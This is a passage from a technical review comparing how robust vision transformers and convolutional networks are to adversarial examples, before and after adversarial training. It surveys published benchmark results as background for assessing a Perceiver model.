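| MLP-Mixer-B/16 (patches, no attention) | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S (newer CNN) | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
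| ResNet-50 (32×4d variant) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At the smallest perturbation limit, ViT-B/16 classified three times as many images correctly as ResNet-50, although it was slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Its lead shrank from 27 percentage points to 5 at a limit of 0.77/255 and almost vanished at 1.3/255. Swin, another transformer, did worse than ResNet-50, so not all transformers share this advantage.

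An ordinary image file can't store a change of 0.26/255, because rounding to whole levels would restore the original image. An attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network to use the budget where the gap is largest.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, by Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), shows the same pattern. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 classified 36.4% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 13.7%. At 1/255 the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%, and at 3/255 both were close to zero. This ViT was pre-trained on a larger dataset, but the extra data explains little of the gap in this test, because a version trained only on the standard ImageNet images still reached 31.7% at 0.3/255.

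Benz and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack to search for the smallest change that would fool each model, measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The average was 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50. The version of ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet needed 0.408, 10% more than ResNet-50, and a larger ViT with the same training data needed only 0.335. Accuracy falls steeply as the attack budget grows, so a modest difference in distance can produce a large difference in accuracy at a given budget.

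### Could weak attacks explain the gap?

In tests by Shao and colleagues, the robustness gap between ViTs and convolutional networks widened under a stronger attack. If the gap were due to gradient masking, which can make a ViT appear more robust than it is, the stronger attack should have narrowed it. The table compares 40-step PGD with AutoAttack at 0.26/255.

| Model | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
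| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 13.2% |

Swin and ConvNeXt looked almost as robust as ViT-B/16 under PGD, but AutoAttack lowered their accuracy far more than it lowered the ViT's.

ViT-B/16 was also harder to fool than ResNet-50 under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The attack uses only the label a model returns and searches for a small change to the input that changes that label. In tests by Benz and colleagues on only 100 images, it needed an average L2 change of 3.980 for ViT-B/16 and 1.740 for ResNet-50. These distances are several times those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the Boundary Attack was far from finding the smallest change.

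Shao and colleagues tested the models without relying on an attack at all. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Because the classifiers had not learned to handle noise, the team placed a denoising network in front of each one. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, then no change with an L2 norm below

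R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.32. The probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had a certified accuracy of 39.7%, compared with 26.8% for ResNet-50. This budget is also very small, at about a third of a level per colour value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, and the team found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNets, which classified only 47.8% of denoised images correctly, against 64.8% for the ViT. Much of the gap in certified accuracy could come from the denoiser.

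### Both families fail at the usual budgets

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested seven models on ImageNet, including three ViTs, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs with large-scale pre-training. With a perturbation budget of about 16/255, PGD reduced all seven to 0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, a version of PGD with a variable step size reduced all eight models tested to 0%.

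Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, ViT-B/16 kept 23.1% accuracy on ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept 11.8%, and the larger BiT model, a CNN, kept 60.9%. Judged by this attack alone, BiT would have seemed by far the most robust model, even though PGD fooled it every time.

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs are no more secure than CNNs against a white-box attacker. This is compatible with the ViTs' lead at very small perturbation budgets, because every model failed Mahmood and colleagues' test, so it could not show which models were more robust.

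Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed a measure that can still separate models at 0% accuracy. Robust accuracy counts an image as lost whether one perturbation can fool the model or a vast number can. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, estimates how common the successful perturbations are:

1. Choose a random direction in the space of all possible changes, and fix the length of the change at ε.
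2. Let PGD search only for changes within an angle α of that direction.
3. Find the smallest α at which PGD succeeds, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.
4. Average the result over 100 directions, and then over all images that the attack can fool.

A larger average angle means successful perturbations are rarer. Olivier and Raj tested a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. The model classified 97% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Its average angle was about 10.5 degrees (0.183 radians). An undefended ResNet-18 had an angle of 10.3 degrees, or 12.9 degrees when its training included random cropping and resizing. After adversarial training, the angle was about 32 degrees.

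A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An average of 10 degrees therefore means an attacker can start from almost any direction and find a successful change nearby. The ViT was no better than an ordinary CNN in this respect.

Olivier and Raj think this challenges Shao and colleagues' claim that ViTs are more robust. But an L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about 2.3/255 per colour value. The ViTs that Shao and colleagues tested also lost almost all their accuracy at a similar perturbation size on ImageNet. The sparsity result also comes from a single ViT, and the comparison assumes that each cluster of successful perturbations is about the same size in both models.

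### Fine detail and convolutional layers

Shao and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to the patterns they learn. Gradual changes of brightness across an image are low-frequency, while sharp edges and pixel-level noise are high-frequency. The team suggests that CNNs rely more on high-frequency patterns that correlate with the label but mean little to a person, and that these are easy to disturb.

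To test this, they computed an ordinary PGD perturbation, kept only its lowest or only its highest frequencies, and added the result to the image. The table gives accuracy at 2.6/255.

| Model | Unaltered | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
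| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The plain ViT withstood the high-frequency part of the perturbation much better than the other models, but the low-frequency part lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 19 for ResNet-50 and 6 for ConvNeXt. An attacker who used only low frequencies might therefore find a ViT easier to fool than some CNNs. The experiment does not settle this, because the team filtered the perturbation after running PGD rather than searching for the best low-frequency attack.

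Benz and colleagues filtered the images themselves and reached a similar conclusion. CNNs lost accuracy faster when fine detail was missing, while ViTs lost it fastest when only fine detail remained.

The hybrid model in the table processes the image with a ResNet before passing it to the transformer. Adding the ResNet raised accuracy on unaltered images from 75.7% to 84.0%, but at 0.26/255 it lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack and from 48.9% to 45.5% under PGD. Another hybrid, T2T-ViT-14, repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before its main transformer layers. It had 12.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a version with ten more transformer layers had 20.8%.

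The version of Perceiver IO that begins with a convolutional layer was more accurate than the pixel-only version. If it behaves like the hybrid ViTs, the gain in accuracy could come with some loss of robustness. But a single convolutional layer is a much smaller addition than a ResNet, and T2T-ViT also differed from the plain ViTs in its training data.

Attention is evidently not necessary for an advantage over a ResNet. MLP-Mixer has no attention and no ordinary convolutional layers beyond the patch step, yet it withstood AutoAttack at 0.26/255 far better than ResNet-50 did. It did poorly when Benz and colleagues added one fixed pattern to every image, with a budget of 10/255. MLP-Mixer misclassified at least 95% of the images, even if the pattern was computed on a different model. A fixed pattern computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 12.2% of the time. Removing most of the convolution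 can therefore leave a network very vulnerable to some attacks.

### Shift invariance

Another explanation, from Benz and colleagues, is that CNNs are shift-invariant, meaning they respond similarly to a pattern wherever it appears. An attacker can exploit this by placing faint copies of a misleading pattern all over the image, each of which adds evidence for the wrong class.

They illustrated the idea with two training images, one of a vertical black stripe in the centre of a grey background and the other of a horizontal stripe. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Each network had fewer than five million parameters. They then used two attacks to search for the smallest L2 change that would make a network confuse the images.

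| Network | Carlini–Wagner attack | DDN attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The change that fooled the CNN contained stripes across the whole image. The change that fooled the fully connected network was mainly a single stripe in the centre, where the network had seen stripes in training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the fully connected network was about as hard to fool as the ViT, even though it has no attention. This fits the idea that shift invariance made the CNN easier to fool.

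Two images are very little evidence, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague. The two attacks' figures for the ViT also differ by a factor of two. Both attacks were designed to find the same minimum, so at least one of them ended far from it.

The Perceiver's architecture does not make it shift-invariant, because its position features let it treat the same colour differently in different places. If shift invariance makes networks easier to fool, this should help the Perceiver resist adversarial inputs. But the Perceiver trains on random crops, which show it the same object in many positions, so it may learn to respond similarly wherever an object appears.

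### Model size and training data

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared several sizes of ViT and ResNet after pre-training on datasets of about 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. All the models were then trained further on ImageNet. The attacks could change each colour value by one level, or 1/255.

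When trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. With 12.8 million pre-training images, the ResNets were more robust to the one-step attack and the ViTs were more robust to PGD. Larger models and more pre-training data generally improved robustness, but with 300 million images, robustness to PGD levelled off above about 300 million parameters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that the two families were about equally vulnerable to PGD overall.

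They suspect that the ViT's patch layer explains why it did relatively badly under the one-step attack. This layer combines all the pixels in a patch, so even the first gradient forms a pattern coordinated over a large area. An attack that takes several steps can build such a pattern against a ResNet too.

Their PGD attack was fairly weak. It took eight steps, each one eighth of a colour level, so a value starting from the original image could reach the edge of the budget only if all eight steps went in the same direction. AutoAttack might have produced a different ranking, as it did for Swin and ConvNeXt.

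The finding that pre-training helps also conflicts with the results of Shao and colleagues, who saw no benefit. In their tests at 0.26/255, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.2% for the variant without pre-training. But the pre-trained model was also trained differently, using social-media hashtags instead of ordinary labels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide better evidence about the amount of data, since they varied the dataset within each family of models.

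Among the same models trained only on ImageNet, ViTs were more robust to PGD than ResNets of similar size but less robust to the common corruptions in ImageNet-C. With 300 million pre-training images, the ViTs did better than the ResNets on most corruptions.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the models on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ViTs with 32 × 32 patches classified the images by shape more often than those with 16 × 16 patches. If smaller patches encourage a network to rely on texture, a Perceiver that reads single pixels could rely on it heavily, despite having no small filters. But two patch sizes are too few to show whether the trend continues down to one pixel, and the Perceiver differs from a ViT in other ways.

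### Attacks that move between families

An adversarial image made for one model often fools another of the same family. Mahmood and colleagues measured how often this happened on ImageNet with perturbations of about 16/255, using images that both models classified correctly before the attack. For each pair of models, they reported the result of the most successful of three attacks.

| Attack computed on | Fools ViT-L/16 | Fools BiT-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-152 |
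|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

Attacks transferred easily between ViTs and between the two ResNets, but much less often between ViTs and CNNs. Convolution explains only part of this difference, because images made to fool BiT-50, which is also a CNN, fooled ResNet-50 only a quarter of the time. Attacks on ViT-B/16 also worked much less often, 39.6% of the time, on a ViT-L/16 that took larger images.

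Adversarial images made for ViTs fooled CNNs more often than the reverse. Benz and colleagues also found this at a perturbation limit of 16/255, where 31.7% of images made for ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 and 17.7% of those made for ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16. Shao and colleagues suggest that attacks on ViTs depend less on high-frequency patterns specific to one model. At 1/255, the attacks by Bhojanapalli and colleagues hardly transferred between the two families, lowering the other family's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

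Mahmood and colleagues showed that low transfer did not protect a system that picks a ViT or a BiT model at random for each image. An attack that always fooled the ViT would fool the BiT model only 26.3% of the time, leaving the system with about 37% accuracy. But they also built an attack that combined the gradients of both models, weighting the ViT's gradient by its attention, to find changes that would fool both. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet.

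A Perceiver might also misclassify few of the adversarial images made for a ResNet or a ViT, but that result would not replace a white-box test.

### A comparison of self-supervised models

Self-supervised training trains a network on unlabeled images, often to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven models trained this way. They could compare ResNet and ViT versions for two of the methods, DINO and MoCoV3.

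Each model's average accuracy over many attacks was compared with its accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracy of DINO's ResNet-50 fell from 75.3% to 34.2%, a relative drop of 55%.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | ViT of similar size | ViT-B, about four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55% | – | 42% |
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 61% | 51% |

The ViT was more robust than the ResNet when trained with DINO and less robust when trained with MoCoV3. The DINO models differed in size, which may account for some of the ViT's lead. With MoCoV3, even a ViT four times as large did worse than the ResNet. These results are good evidence that a ViT's advantage depends on how it is trained.

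These averages combine attacks on single images with fixed patterns applied to every image. They also combine strong and weak attacks, so a model with a respectable average may still fail completely under the strongest one. Çağatan and colleagues also used published models, so the ResNet and ViT versions of a method may differ in details such as training length.

### Training can matter as much as architecture

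The table shows cases in which the same kind of network gave very different results after a change in its training or under a different attack.

| Network | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Sharpness-aware training, no large-scale pre-training | AutoAttack accuracy, 0.26/255 | 39.8% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | More pre-training images | PGD accuracy, 0.3/255 | 31.7% | 36.4% |
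| ResNet-50 | More pre-training images, different labels | PGD accuracy, 0.3/255 | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCoV3 instead of MoCoV1 | Relative drop under attack | 71% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | RICAP data augmentation | Adversarial sparsity | 0.180 | 0.272 |
| Swin-S | AutoAttack instead of PGD | Accuracy, 0.26/255 | 40.0% | 7.9% |

Sharpness-aware training searches for weights that still work well after a small harmful change to them. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the ViT trained this way scored 20 percentage points higher than the standard ViT-B/16, which is not much less than the 27-point gap between the standard ViT and ResNet-50 at the same budget.

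The models in the 2021 comparisons also differed in size and in accuracy on unaltered images. ViT-B/16 has 87 million parameters, and the ResNet-50 that Shao and colleagues tested has 25 million. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture when comparing published models.

Shao and colleagues chose separately tuned models because, they argued, a single training recipe could favour some architectures over others. Their results are therefore useful for choosing between existing models, but they can't isolate the effect of architecture. Bai, Mei and colleagues tested that effect more directly in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) by training transformers and convolutional networks with the same recipe.

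## What remains of the difference after adversarial training?

After adversarial training, transformers and CNNs of similar size withstand the attack used in training about equally well. Transformers often do better against attacks not used in training. The evidence comes from image classifiers such as ViTs, Swin, ResNets and ConvNeXt, and none of the comparisons includes a Perceiver.

Models with ordinary training differ in robustness only at very small perturbation budgets, and few attackers would limit themselves to those. Adversarially trained ImageNet models still classify roughly 25% to 60% of images correctly at 4/255, so differences between them can still be measured. Someone worried about attacks would also choose these models. However, their scores reflect both the architecture itself and how well it responds to adversarial training.

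### A matched pair of models

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and DeiT-S (about 22 million) on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The models classified 76.9% and 76.8% of unaltered images correctly. After ordinary training, DeiT-S had a small lead under AutoAttack, with 22.1% accuracy against 17.8% at a perturbation budget of about 0.26/255, and both models fell to 0% at 4/255. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 27 percentage points at the smaller budget, but their ViT was more than three times the size of their ResNet-50.

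The team then trained both models adversarially, using one PGD step with a budget of 4/255 for each training image. They used a different recipe for each model because neither did well with the other's. DeiT-S learned almost nothing when adversarial training began with its usual heavy augmentation, scoring about 4% under a five-step PGD attack. Its score rose to about 44% when the team increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and light augmentation was stable but lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its augmentation. The final comparison therefore used the same data, training length and training attack for both models, but kept the optimiser and augmentation that suited each.

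Switching to the transformer's activation function did help the CNN. An activation function is a simple nonlinear function that a network applies to the numbers between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, which has a similar shape but bends smoothly. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 after adversarial training.

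| Model | Activation | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Changing the activation function removed the transformer's entire nine-point lead under AutoAttack. A plausible reason is that a jump in the activation function's slope makes the gradient at one image a poor predictor of the gradient at a slightly altered one. Adversarial training relies on gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights.

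Another defence also seems to need smooth activations. It penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels of ordinary images, instead of training on attacked images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that this works well on transformers with smooth activations, reaching 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 56% for the best adversarial training, while using 60% of the compute.

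### Patches and unusual photographs

Bai and colleagues also tested the models with ordinary training against patches built from a fixed collection of textures and covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The team suspected that data augmentation explained the gap, since DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into training images, and ResNet-50 had not. Adding CutMix raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and combining it with random colour and geometry changes raised it to 52.4%, so here too the transformer's advantage came from its training.

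DeiT-S was weaker than ResNet-50 against the gradient-based patch attacks of Fu and colleagues, who reported accuracies of 6.25% and 24.00%. That gap also shrinks when the attack improves. Croce and Hein tried every patch position on the ViT's grid and every position centred on a corner of the grid, then used most of the computation on the most damaging fifth. On a different set of images, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. After adversarial training on small changes to the whole image, DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy under the same patch attack and ResNet-50 kept 14.5%.

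The transformer kept a clear advantage on images that are difficult but not adversarial. Bai and colleagues tested this, again after ordinary training, on ImageNet-A, a set of hard real photographs; ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions to images; and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes an object's local texture but keeps its shape. The table gives an error score for ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

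| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Better training closed only part of the gap. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs did not give it the same advantage either, and it scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A. The team concluded that the transformer's architecture was responsible for the advantage. This conclusion does not extend to adversarial attacks, against which the two architectures ended up equally robust.

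### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is a CNN whose designers started from a ResNet and added features from transformers one at a time. Croce and Hein repeated these steps to find out which features affect robustness. They trained each intermediate network adversarially for 16 epochs and tested it on 1,000 images, first at 4/255 and then against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, which the training had not included.

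| Network | 4/255 | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with depth-wise convolutions and wider layers | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| with its layers distributed differently | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| with a patch stem | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with a patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

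A patch stem is a first layer that cuts the image into separate squares, as in a ViT. A depth-wise convolution filters each channel separately. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The components interact. GELU added 1.5 points to the plain ResNet but 6.0 points to the one with a patch stem. The patch stem made almost no difference at 4/255 without GELU, yet it doubled accuracy under the L2 attack. Croce and Hein suspect the stem works by reducing the number of input dimensions, which would make the two kinds of attack more alike. The gain from GELU is also much smaller here than the nine points Bai and colleagues found, so it evidently depends on the training recipe too. Moving layers between stages had little effect.

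Croce and Hein then trained some of the networks for 100 epochs. ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2% at 4/255, compared with 41.7% for XCiT-S, a transformer of similar size that another researcher had trained. ResNet-50 with GELU scored 36.7%, and adding the patch stem and depth-wise convolutions raised this to 44.0%, so these three changes to a standard ResNet-50 were enough to overtake XCiT-S.

ConvNeXt's 4.5-point lead over XCiT may not come entirely from its architecture, because ConvNeXt was trained against a slightly stronger attack. XCiT is also not a pure transformer, since each of its blocks contains convolutions. DeiT-S, which has no convolutions after its patch layer, scored 35.6%.

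### Attention or layout?

A ViT differs from ConvNeXt in layout as well as in its use of attention. It keeps the same number of patches throughout, whereas ConvNeXt starts with small patches and merges them in stages. To separate these differences, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used a third network, Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has a ViT's layout but uses depth-wise convolutions instead of attention.

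They also replaced the patch stem with a convolutional stem, a short stack of small convolutions that shrinks the image gradually. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for models with 22 to 29 million parameters after 300 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255. An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to the colour values.

| Model | Stem | 4/255 | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
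| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

With a patch stem, replacing attention with convolution changed no figure by more than a point. This is probably the best available evidence that attention itself makes little difference after adversarial training. ConvNeXt's layout added over four points at 4/255, and the convolutional stem added about as much to the ViT. With the convolutional stem, attention outperformed convolution by about two points at 4/255.

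The benefit of a convolutional stem does not necessarily contradict Croce and Hein's finding that a patch stem helped, because their patch stem replaced the ResNet's original first layers, which differ from Singh and colleagues' stack of convolutions. Singh and colleagues consider it an open question why their stem helps so much against L1 and L2 attacks.

Convolutional layers made ViTs easier to fool after ordinary training, but a convolutional stem made them harder to fool after adversarial training. The version of Perceiver IO that begins with a convolutional layer may therefore be a better candidate for adversarial training than the pixel-only version, although its single layer is much simpler than the stem tested in ViTs.

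### Attacks not used in training

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared 20 architectures on CIFAR-10. They trained them all with the same settings against PGD at 8/255, then attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack at that budget and with PGD under L1 and L2 budgets. Their worst-case score counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

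| Architecture | Type | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8% | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither attention nor ordinary convolution | 62.9% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| VGG | Older CNN | 84.3% | 41.7% | 25.3% |
| Swin | Transformer with local windows | 80.4% | 41.3% | 25.0% |
| ResNet | CNN | 87.9% | 45.4% | 14.3% |
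| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 73.8% | 33.7% | 8.8% |

ResNet ranked second of the 20 architectures under AutoAttack but eighteenth in the worst case, while PVTv2 ranked fourteenth under AutoAttack and first in the worst case. Liu and colleagues conclude that CNNs tend to overfit to the attack they train on.

The L2 attack permits a smaller overall change than the attack at 8/255. Its L2 budget was 1.5, while shifting every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74. But the L2 attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels and change them by far more than 8/255, which the models never saw in training. The worst-case ranking also depends on the budgets. If the L1 and L2 budgets were small enough, the attack at 8/255 would determine most worst-case results and the CNNs would lead.

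The ImageNet results go in the same direction, but the gaps are smaller. In Croce and Hein's tests of the 100-epoch models, DeiT-S scored 10.6 points lower than ConvNeXt-T at 4/255. It scored higher under L1 and L2 attacks, attacks that could change any 100 pixels, and attacks on a frame two pixels wide. Patch attacks affected the two models about equally. Singh and colleagues tested larger models with convolutional stems and about 87 million parameters. ConvNeXt-B scored 56.1% and ViT-B 54.7% at 4/255, but under the L2 attack ConvNeXt-B scored 49.1% and ViT-B 56.3%.

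Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' wider robustness to attention, which they think produces sparser weights, with more of them close to zero. They support this with a theoretical bound on how much worse a model can do on new attacked images than on its training images. They also varied how many of the four stages in CoAtNet, a hybrid network, used attention, but the results support their explanation only weakly.

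| Stages with attention | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% |
| 1 | 26.7% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 30.3% |

Models with no attention and models with three stages of it differ by less than three points. MLP-Mixer has no attention and still finished sixth of 20. Directly pushing a ResNet towards sparser weights raised its worst-case accuracy by only about two points, a small part of its deficit. On ImageNet, the ViT's lead over the ResNet in worst-case accuracy fell from 15 points to 5. The ResNet's weights also became almost as sparse as the ViT's there, as the theory would predict, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

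The test of patch sizes is more directly relevant to the Perceiver. Smaller patches made the transformers equally or more robust to the attack they had trained on, but less robust to the other attacks.

| Model | Patch size | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 8 | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| ViT | 4 | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| ViT | 2 | 38.0% | 23.8% |
| PVTv2 | 4 | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| PVTv2 | 1 | 46.6% | 21.1% |

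If fine-grained input is the cause, an adversarially trained Perceiver that reads single pixels could look strong against the attack it trained on but be weak against others. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that small patches make a model work more locally, like a CNN. Their explanation would not apply to a Perceiver, whose latents can attend to the whole image from the first layer.

### How much depends on training, size and data?

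The gaps between architectures are often smaller than the gain from a better training recipe. The table shows the effect of single changes in Singh and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from an ordinarily trained classifier | ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| Then add heavy augmentation | ViT-S | 39.1% | 39.2% |
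| Then train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | ViT-S | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Add heavy augmentation | ConvNeXt-T | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| Then train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Use three attack steps in training instead of two | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Use about four times as many parameters | ViT, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 54.7% |

By comparison, the final gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stems was 1.4 points.

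Other teams found similarly large effects. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) raised XCiT's robust accuracy from 29.4% to 41.8% by increasing the training budget gradually, strengthening weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and using weaker augmentation. Weaker augmentation gave the largest gain, which seems to conflict with ConvNeXt-T's benefit from heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues explain that heavy augmentation works if the network starts from a normally trained classifier. Training failed when they tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights.

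A single architecture can therefore rank very differently depending on its training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), ViT-B scored 28.8% after ten epochs of standard adversarial training and 34.6% with a modified method. The same changes raised Swin-B only from 37.9% to 38.6%. Singh and colleagues reached 50.0% with ViT-B after 50 epochs, and they cite another team's ViT-B that reached 53.5% after 300. These ViT-B scores span about 25 points, more than the difference between any two architectures of equal size and training in Singh and colleagues' own experiments.

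Extra data has helped most on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) scored 44.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading model on RobustBench in April 2026, a much larger WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, scored 73.7%. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues gained nothing further by starting from a classifier pre-trained on a larger collection of photographs. They did not add images to the adversarial training itself, so doing that might still help.

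### Which architectures lead?

CNNs rank highest on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In April 2026, the top two entries both used WideResNet-94-16, and the second added a post-training step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals.

On ImageNet, neither convolutional networks nor transformers have a clear lead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew on the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025. These included the convolutional ConvNeXt-L, the transformer Swin-L, a smaller version of each, and three models built on the two large ones. In the paper's tests, ConvNeXt-L correctly classified 78.8% of unaltered images and 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also names Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as examples of the gains from larger models.

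The smaller versions allow a closer comparison because one team trained both for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Singh and colleagues measured 56.2% for that team's Swin-B and 55.8% for its ConvNeXt-B. The two models have almost the same number of parameters, and the 0.4-point gap is too small to show whether attention or convolution is more robust.

Convolution has a slight advantage in a more recent test on a different task, judging which of two images looks more like a third. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Versions with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, often did better than ViTs of similar size. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here the fine-tuning raised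 it, from 85.1% to 91.1% for one ViT.

### Adversarial training for a Perceiver

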